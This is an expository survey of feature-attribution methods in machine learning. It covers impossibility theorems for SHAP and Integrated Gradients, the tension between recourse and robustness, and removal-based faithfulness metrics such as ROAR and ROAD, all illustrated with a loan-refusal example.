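People who read an attribution often want to know how the model behaves near the input. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on the hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat such questions as hypothesis tests. Let $F_1$ be the set of models for which the answer is yes and $F_0$ the set for which it is no. The user sees the attribution $\phi(f,x)$ but not the model $f$, and applies some rule $h$ that turns the scores into a probability of answering yes. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

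$$\text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\phi(f,x)),\qquad \text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in F_0}\bigl(1-h(\phi(f,x))\bigr).$$

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability of a correct yes, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct no. Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

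$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave one way near the input and another way farther from it. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces meet this condition, and neural networks meet it easily. Second, the question must concern only a neighbourhood of the input, while the reference distribution assigns some probability outside that neighbourhood.

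If a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's score as the output minus the average output over the reference distribution. Let the reference be uniform on (−1, 1) and the input be $x=0$. The models $f=x$, $f=-x$ and $f=0$ all output 0 at the input and average 0 over the reference, so all three get a score of 0, even though the first is rising at the input, the second is falling and the third is flat.

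The same argument works for scores other than 0. Let $m(x)=\max(0,|x|-\tfrac12)$, which is zero between −1/2 and 1/2, rises towards both ends of the interval, and has an average of 1/8. Subtracting $8m(x)$ from each model lowers its average by 1 without changing it between −1/2 and 1/2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Average output | Score | Behaviour near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rises |
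| $-x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Falls |
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flat |
| $x-8m(x)$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | Rises |
| $-x-8m(x)$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | Falls |
| $-8m(x)$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | Flat |

With other multiples of $m$, we can produce any score, positive or negative, together with any of the three behaviours. The general proof uses this idea, and linearity extends it to many features. In a model that sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function, so we can adjust the functions one at a time to match any target list of scores.

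If a model from $F_0$ and a model from $F_1$ have the same attribution, the rule $h$ receives the same scores for both, so it outputs yes with the same probability $q$. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$, so the two sum to at most 1.

A single fixed reference does not help. With the reference at −1, the model $f=x$ gets a score of 1 at the input 0. A model that equals $-x$ above −1/2 and drops steadily to −1 as $x$ falls from −1/2 to −1 gets the same score, because its output at the reference is also −1. The plain gradient can separate the first three models in the table, with values of 1, −1 and 0, because it is not complete. But it gives only the slope at the input, and a model that rises at 0 may start to fall at 0.01.

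The scores can mislead for ordinary models too, not just for the least favourable ones discussed so far. For $f=x$ with the uniform reference, the score at any input is $x$. At −1/2 the score is therefore −1/2, which is negative because the output is below average, even though raising the feature raises the output. Anyone who reads the sign as the direction of the effect will be wrong at half of all inputs. A reader who knows that the model is linear can correct for this, but there is no general correction for nonlinear models.

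### Trained networks, and asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test examples. Rules based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

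The results on tabular data fit the theorem well, since the methods not covered by the theorem sometimes did better. The image results are harder to interpret because those methods failed there too, so completeness and linearity cannot fully explain the failures. The experiments used only twenty examples per dataset, but they tested ordinary trained networks rather than functions built to make an attribution fail.

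Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model on enough nearby inputs to answer it. Suppose a refused applicant asks whether at least 5% of the changes they could make would reverse the decision. If so, the probability that 100 random changes would all fail to reverse it is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Harder questions require more evaluations of the model. The brute-force version in the paper takes roughly 20,000, far more than Integrated Gradients.

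The number of queries needed can also grow exponentially with the number of features. If a decision changes only when ten features are all in the top tenth of their ranges, a random query has a one in ten billion chance of finding the change. Direct querying is therefore practical for narrow questions but impractical for some broad ones. It also requires access to the model, which a lender has but an applicant usually doesn't.

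### Recourse against robustness

A rejected applicant wants an explanation that points towards approval, and it seems fair that nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method can meet both requirements.

Their definition of recourse is generous. Suppose a person at $x$ can move at most a distance $\delta$, and let $T(x)$ be the set of points within reach that would satisfy them. An attribution is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

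$$\phi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

The scores, treated as a vector, must point toward any one of the person's options, and the vector can have any nonzero length. If the person has no options, the scores can be anything. The definition of robustness is equally weak. It requires only that the attribution be continuous, so it may change quickly as the input changes but may not jump.

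The proof considers people between two decision boundaries. A model with one feature refuses everyone between −6 and 6, approves everyone below −7 or above 7, and changes gradually from refusal to approval in the gaps. People can move by at most 8. Someone at 5 can reach 7 by moving up but only −3 by moving down, so their score must be positive. Someone at −5 can gain approval only by moving down, so their score must be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere between −5 and 5. Everyone in that range can gain approval by moving in at least one direction, but a score of zero indicates neither direction. So the score must either be discontinuous or fail to show someone a way to gain approval.

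Both directions work for people between −1 and 1, so they have more options than anyone else. The only problem is that the explanation must switch from one direction to the other at some point.

Fokkema and colleagues show that such a model exists for any reach $\delta$ and any measure of satisfaction that depends only on the old and new outputs, except in trivial cases where nobody can be satisfied or everybody already is. With many features, they apply the same construction along a line through the input space. Even a simple function such as $f(x)=x^2$ causes the conflict if people want to raise the output, because people with negative $x$ may have to decrease it while those with positive $x$ may have to increase it.

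Their own example is a website that checks profile pictures. Its model rejects a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is too small. If the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter can fix the picture. For one such picture, the gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave every pixel a score of zero. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, which suggests brightening the whole picture evenly, but that would leave the contrast unchanged.

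A counterfactual explanation at the smallest possible distance always provides recourse if an option is in reach, but it may not be robust, because the nearest option can change suddenly when the applicant's figures change slightly. This problem does not arise with the lender from the earlier example, which requires an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10. Its approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved points stays inside the region. Every refused applicant therefore has exactly one nearest approved point, which moves smoothly as the applicant's figures change. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this holds for any convex approved region.

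Suppose instead that the lender approves anyone who meets either condition. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 is 10 away from meeting either one. If the income were 31, the nearest counterfactual would change only the income, raising it by 9, and if instead the debt were 19, it would change only the debt, cutting it by 9. These two applicants differ by a thousand pounds on each figure but get entirely different advice. Exact ties are rare, but as Fokkema and colleagues point out, everyone near a tie has a close neighbour who receives a very different explanation.

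One way to avoid the conflict is to give a set of explanations instead of a single one. The applicant and their neighbours would all be told that either more income or less debt would be enough. In the one-feature model, everyone between −1 and 1 would be told that they could move in either direction. An option would still disappear at −1 or 1, where it goes out of reach, but nobody's advice would flip to its opposite. Another way is to explain the decision with more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, even though no single instruction about the background pixels is.

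If neither is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. This seems right, provided that the advice still works once the person has followed it. A benchmark that rewards smooth explanations may therefore penalise a method because its advice is correct.

### Completeness against local slopes

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give an earlier proof, about heatmaps that explain images, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They consider models made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are. Within one piece, each feature has the same effect everywhere, so it seems natural for the explanation to be the same everywhere too, a property they call weak dependence on the input. The gradient has this property, but no complete attribution can have it in general. A complete attribution's scores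 must sum to the output, which varies within a piece, so the scores must vary too.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove the result for a looser kind of completeness, in which one only has to be able to work out the output from the scores and the input. Their argument counts numbers. A linear function of $D$ features has $D$ weights and a constant, which makes $D+1$ numbers, and an attribution has room for only $D$. (This assumes that nobody packs two numbers into one, for instance by interleaving their digits.)

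Their example for Integrated Gradients uses a model that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. The reference is (0, 0).

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

At all three inputs, $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$, but Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ first at (1.5, 1.5), ties them at (2, 2) and ranks $x_1$ first at (4, 4). This happens because the path from the reference crosses the region where $x_2$ matters more, and that region takes up a larger part of a short path. The scores correctly describe how the output built up from zero, but they are a poor guide to how it would respond to further changes in the inputs. Whether the rankings are wrong depends on which of these the user wants to know.

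Srinivas and Fleuret escape the conflict by giving scores to the network's internal constants as well as to its inputs. For a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b,$$

where $b$ is the list of constants. The scores now add up to the output and also stay the same in the right way within each piece. The price is that some of the credit goes to things that are not features. For the earlier function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the whole output at $x=2$ goes to a constant inside the network and none to $x$. An engineer may be able to use that information, but a loan applicant can do nothing with it.

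### No explanation fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general reason for such conflicts. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, fit a linear model to the black box. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they fit it and how they measure the error.

The theorem is that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood. Let $d$ be the worst-case error of the best simple model over the whole input space. Even if an explanation fits one neighbourhood well, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. For example, the best line for $x^2$ near 0 is approximately $y = 0$, which is off by at most about 0.01 between −0.1 and 0.1. Over the whole interval from −1 to 1, every line is off by at least 1/2 somewhere, so $d = 1/2$, and the line $y = 0$ is off by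 1 at both ends.

The proof finds a point where the explanation is badly wrong and draws a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem therefore amounts to little more than the observation that a line cannot match a curve everywhere. It does not apply to linear models, because one explanation can then be right everywhere. But the methods still give different results on a linear model with continuous features. The gradient returns the weights, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

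To test the proof's practical consequence, Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from data on countries, altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, and measured how far the prediction moved. If an explanation is good, the prediction should move little. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they set the features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when they added random noise instead. Which method performs best therefore depends largely on how the features are altered, so calling one method the most faithful means little without specifying the alteration.

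Correlated features add yet another conflict, since, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, no total ranking of them can be both faithful and stable.

### Do worst cases matter?

One could object that all of these theorems prove only that bad models exist. Training may seldom produce such models, since it doesn't sample at random from everything a network could compute.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how much simplicity would be needed for an explanation to be informative. Suppose a user knows that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees of a certain depth, and sees its output for one input. The explanation is informative if it lets the user rule out something about the model's outputs on other inputs that the first output had not already ruled out. More exactly, consider the models in the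 class that match the output, and the subset that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, the subset can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample than the full set can.

This is a low bar, but many explanations fail it when the class is rich.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on both slope and curvature |
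| SHAP with independent removal | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee of being the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | None of the classes above | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The negative results all use the same argument. In a rich model class, one can change a model in a tiny region so that it produces any required explanation, without changing its outputs on the sample. The argument holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. This is a problem for the common practice of averaging many SHAP explanations to understand a model as a whole.

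SHAP fails even for additive models, where it works best, when each component is a tree of unlimited depth. In an additive model, each score is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average. But a tree of unlimited depth can jump arbitrarily often, so we can't infer a component's value at one income from its value at the next.

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is more informative because no closer point can have a different outcome. In the loan example, the straight-line distance from (30, 15) to (40, 10) is about 11.2. If (40, 10) is guaranteed to be the nearest approved point, the lender refuses everyone closer than that. Without the guarantee, we know only that (40, 10) itself is approved. According to Günther and colleagues, practical methods find counterfactuals by heuristic search and don't guarantee that they are the nearest.

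These results partly support the objection. Local explanations carry information if the model is simple enough and the user knows it is. But a lender who publishes only a list of scores does not assure the user that the model is simple. If the model is a tree of depth three, it has at most eight leaves, so the lender could publish the tree. A tree of depth 20 also counts as limited, yet it can have about a million leaves. SHAP is formally informative for such trees, but it may rule out too little to be useful.

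The objection is stronger against the demand for certainty. Günther and colleagues ask what a user can rule out completely, and they leave arguments from probability to future work. Someone who thinks very jagged models are unlikely can still learn from a gradient, just as people learn from a few measurements without proof that nothing odd happens in between. So the theorems remove the guarantee that the axioms seemed to offer, but they don't show how often attributions mislead in practice. The near-chance results on trained networks are better evidence of that, though limited.

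### Was SHAP ever meant for this?

Defenders of SHAP can also reply that it was never meant to predict what would happen if a feature changed. It divides the difference between one output and the average output among the features. When $f=x$ and the input is 0, there is no difference to divide, so a score of 0 is correct. On this view, Bilodeau and colleagues have shown that SHAP is bad at a task it wasn't designed for.

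This reply correctly defends the formula but fails to defend how people use it. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who reads the scores as a guide to what would happen to a patient if someone acted on the highlighted feature. That reading is natural, and a bar chart of scores includes no warning against it. Researchers have also proposed such explanations for detecting discrimination and advising people on recourse, both of which require knowing how the output would change. Anyone who makes this reply therefore has to give up those uses, which is close to what the researchers who proved the theorem wanted.

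Others think that critics expect too much. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the newsletter Mindful Modeler, objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. It accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for research. Günther and colleagues take a similar view when the stakes are low. They consider local explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where a wrong hint wastes some time and the next test will expose it. In medical and lending decisions, the patient or loan applicant usually has no later test to expose a wrong explanation.

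One can also give up one of the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive. It keeps linearity, starts from very simple functions whose explanation seems clear, and adds up their attributions to get the attribution of a full model. Without completeness, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues no longer applies. But dropping completeness does not by itself make the scores useful, because a method that gives every feature a score of zero is also linear.

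## Scores that remove or perturb features

Proofs cannot show how often attributions mislead on trained networks, so researchers also test them experimentally. Nobody knows the correct explanation for most trained models, so the usual test alters the input and measures how the output changes. If income was the main reason for a refusal, changing the income should lower the model's score for refusal, and changing unimportant features should not. Anyone who can query the model can run such a test. The result depends on which features the tester alters, what replaces them and which response counts as success.

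### The scores and their formulas

Let $s(x)$ be the model's support for the output being explained, usually the probability of the predicted class. Let $x^{\setminus S}$ be the input without the features in $S$, and $x^S$ the input with only those features. A tester removes a feature by replacing it with something else, such as a reference value, an average colour, a blur or random noise. In a text, the tester can delete the words instead.

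Two of the scores check the numbers in an attribution $\phi$. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues in 2019, subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the actual change in output with the change that the attribution predicts:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower is better. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, removes random sets of features of a fixed size and correlates the drop in support with the sum of the removed features' scores:

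$$\mathrm{FC}=\mathrm{Corr}_S\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr).$$

Doubling every attribution changes the infidelity but not the correlation. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) gives a typical set-up for photographs. It uses 100 random sets, each with about 5% of the image's 150,528 colour values, and replaces the values in each set with the dataset's average colour.

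Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020, apply to an explanation that simply names a set of features $R$:

$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R}).$$

A good explanation has a high COMP and a low SUFF.

When the explanation is a ranking, the tester can remove features step by step, most important first, and plot the support that remains. This is the deletion curve. The insertion curve starts from a blurred or empty input and restores features in the same order. If $S_k$ holds the features removed or restored by step $k$ of $L$, the areas under the curves are approximately

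$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}s(x^{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac1{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}s(x^{S_k}).$$

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The related area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop, $s(x)-\mathrm{Del}$. Some testers also remove the least important features first, in which case a small drop is good.

The benchmark OpenXAI adds noise to features instead of removing them. Its prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU) are

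$$\mathrm{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|s(x)-s(x+\varepsilon_{S_k})\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|s(x)-s(x+\varepsilon_{\bar S_k})\bigr|,$$

where $\varepsilon_{S_k}$ is random noise on the top $k$ features only and $\varepsilon_{\bar S_k}$ is noise on all the others. The benchmark combines the results for different $k$. PGI should be high and PGU low. Because of the absolute values, a rise in support counts as much as a fall.

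### The loan refusal scored

In the loan example, the applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 15, and the approved reference customer has an income of 50 and a debt of 5. Let $s$ be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it approves, and suppose the lender gives "income" as the reason.

Keeping only the applicant's income gives (30, 5), which the model still refuses. SUFF is therefore $1-1=0$, the best possible score. Replacing only the income gives (50, 15), which the model also refuses, so COMP is $1-1=0$, the worst possible score.

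| Stated reason | SUFF (low is good) | COMP (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 |
| Income and debt | 0 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

PGI and PGU disagree in the same way. Adding noise to either figure alone never changes the refusal, so both scores are 0, which is the worst value for PGI and the best for PGU.

Both verdicts are correct about the model. The low income is enough for a refusal, but the model would still refuse the applicant if only the income were higher. An applicant given "income" as the explanation would therefore be right to conclude that their income alone rules them out, but wrong to conclude that a higher income would have led to approval.

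Infidelity similarly depends on the perturbations. If each figure is coded as 1 when it is the applicant's own and 0 when it comes from the reference customer, the Shapley values for refusal are 1/2 each. When the tester replaces one figure at a time, the attribution predicts a drop of 1/2, but the actual drop is 0, so the infidelity is 1/4. When the tester replaces both together, the predicted and actual drops are both 1, so the infidelity is 0, the best possible score.

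### Inputs unlike the training data

All four combinations in the loan example could belong to real customers, but a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this difference in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered images, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

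A drop in support after removal therefore reflects both the importance of the removed features and the model's response to odd inputs. The earlier model $f=x_1$, where $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, has the same problem. At the input (1, 1), removing $x_1$ produces (0, 1), which never occurs. The comprehensiveness of "$x_1$" is 1 for this model but −9 for a model that is identical except that it outputs 10 at (0, 1).

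### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model each time features are removed, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain). They scored the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicated a better method. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs and added two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and an edge detector.

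A test on artificial data supported the idea. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and the worst possible ranking put the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing those 12 features quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 (75% of the features) were gone.

On the photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better than random. The only methods that clearly beat the controls were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients across those copies.

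One objection to ROAR, raised in *GANMEX* (2020), is that it scores a series of retrained models rather than the model that the attributions explain, so it mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Consider again $f=x_1$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. A correct explanation names $x_1$. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model uses $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR scores the correct explanation as if it were useless.

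Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features can make a good explanation score badly. They reply that when accuracy does fall, the removed features very likely mattered to the original model too. That is reasonable, but it means the bad ROAR scores, which were the striking result, are less informative than good ones would have been.

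In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues gave a reason for those bad scores in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, so features with large negative scores stay. A feature can score negatively because it is stronger evidence for another class, yet still reveal a lot about the right one. In their photograph of a kite, the remaining 10% of pixels still showed parts of the kite. Hooker and colleagues' data fit this account. When they squared the scores, which discards the sign, the basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better.

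Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. This leaves the rest of the explained model unchanged and makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. They report the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-scored features and one for removing those with the largest absolute scores.

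| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 photographs | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

They suggest that the collapse in the last row may occur because opposing effects cancel along the straight path. For example, with $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$, reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features, although changing either one alone changes the output. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients scored 30.1 on the same network.

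They take the good results for Integrated Gradients as a sign that their test works, because that method has theoretical support. This is weak evidence, since the axioms behind Integrated Gradients do not guarantee that it describes local behaviour. The test also fills the removed pixels with the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give the method an advantage.

### Filling the gaps less conspicuously

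Information can also leak through the shape and position of the removed region. Suppose a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the tester paints those pixels grey. A retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores poorly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens on real data. They trained a network only on maps of which pixels an attribution method had selected for removal. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

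Their repair, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. The gaps become hard to detect, and rankings of eight attribution methods that had been unrelated come to agree:

| Rankings compared | Correlation with a fixed fill colour | Correlation with the neighbour fill |
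|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it now makes little difference to the ranking. This cuts computing time to under 1% of ROAR's and means the test uses the original model again, which answers the objection in *GANMEX*. But ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, which works because neighbouring pixels are similar. A loan application has no such neighbouring values from which to fill in a missing income.

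Another approach prepares the model for missing inputs in advance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on texts with some words masked, so that gaps are no longer unusual for it. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that the masked texts now counted as normal inputs. A developer can do this before release, but an auditor who fine-tuned a finished model would again be evaluating a different one.

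### Testing the metrics themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already asked whether such scores are reliable. They ranked the explanation methods separately for each image and used statistics from psychological testing to measure how well the rankings agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in this study was 0.48.

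The rankings also depended on details of the procedure. When the tester removed the most important pixels first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best if the average colour replaced the pixels, and SHAP scored best if random colours replaced them. When the tester removed the least important pixels first, the order reversed and the edge detector was among the best, although it does not use the network at all. This is partly because an edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, which a tester can paint over with little effect. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and concluded only that such metrics *can* be unreliable. Their study also predates ROAD.

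Later studies test a metric by altering explanations in ways that have a known effect on quality. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adds increasing amounts of random noise to one method's explanations, so the correct quality ranking is known in advance. Its metric, designed to handle unfamiliar inputs, recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. Passing this test is a fair minimum requirement for a metric, but detecting added noise is easier than choosing between two different methods.

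Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blur attribution maps without using the model or the image. This blurring cannot add information about the model, so it should not improve the score. The 2026 version of the paper includes 81 comparisons for each pairing of a metric with a type of blur, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

| Metric | Comparisons improved by a maximum filter | Comparisons improved by a Gaussian blur |
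|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their surroundings, while removing a solid block removes a whole part of the object. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28%. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither choice depends on the model. This may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

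Song and colleagues do not want to abandon ROAR or ROAD. They ask that authors report how blurry their maps are next to the scores. Other recent work adds further cautions:

- *Optimisation.* *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly. A good result on those curves is then weak evidence about anything else, and the study repeats its evaluation with a second kind of perturbation for this reason.
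- *Unequal removal.* *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some scores remove more information for one attribution method than for another, which makes the comparison unfair. It adjusts for the expected loss.
- *Differences between datasets.* Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, scored LIME, SHAP and a simple removal method on 32 datasets. The complexity of the data and the distributions of the features seemed to affect the scores most, so a score from one dataset says little about how the method will do on another.

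In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter (2026) treats removal scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as definitive measures of quality. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues were more critical in a 2025 comparison, finding that some of the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### Three choices behind every score

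In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega instead argue that the scores disagree mainly because they test different claims. Their example has four features, each present or absent. The model's support is 20 with all four present, and removing just feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features present, the support is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The tester compares three attributions by computing SUFF and COMP from each one's top two features.

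| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | SUFF (low is good) | COMP (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins on one score. The model is not a perverse one, since adding a feature never lowers its support.

Shanklin and colleagues write every such score in one form:

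$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the tester compares with the original, $\ell$ determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. Eight criteria are reconstructed in this form, and each reconstruction must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original criterion does.

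| Criterion | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Output changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Drop in support tracks the summed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Support falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top features altered in growing sets | Support falls | Mean |
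| PGI | Noise on the top features | Output changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Support stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Top features restored in growing sets | Support is high | Mean |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | Output stays the same | Mean |

ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

The disagreement could arise because people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they share one general idea but fill in its details differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that differences in these details explain most of it. All eight criteria use the model's outputs to assess an explanation, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they rely on different interpretations of what the explanation claims.

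They also make an argument that does not rely on the reconstructions. Only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of features or scores does not contain one. For example, listing "income" to explain a refusal may mean that the refusal depends on income or that income was enough for it. Faithfulness is therefore "incompletely specified" until someone decides how people will use the explanation. On this view, a tester should justify the choice of metric for each use instead of looking for one correct metric.

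### Credit refusals in the United States

Shanklin and colleagues test this on a case with legal consequences. Since amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, an American lender who refuses credit has had to give the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose how to select the reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duties remain in force after a 2026 revision of the rules.

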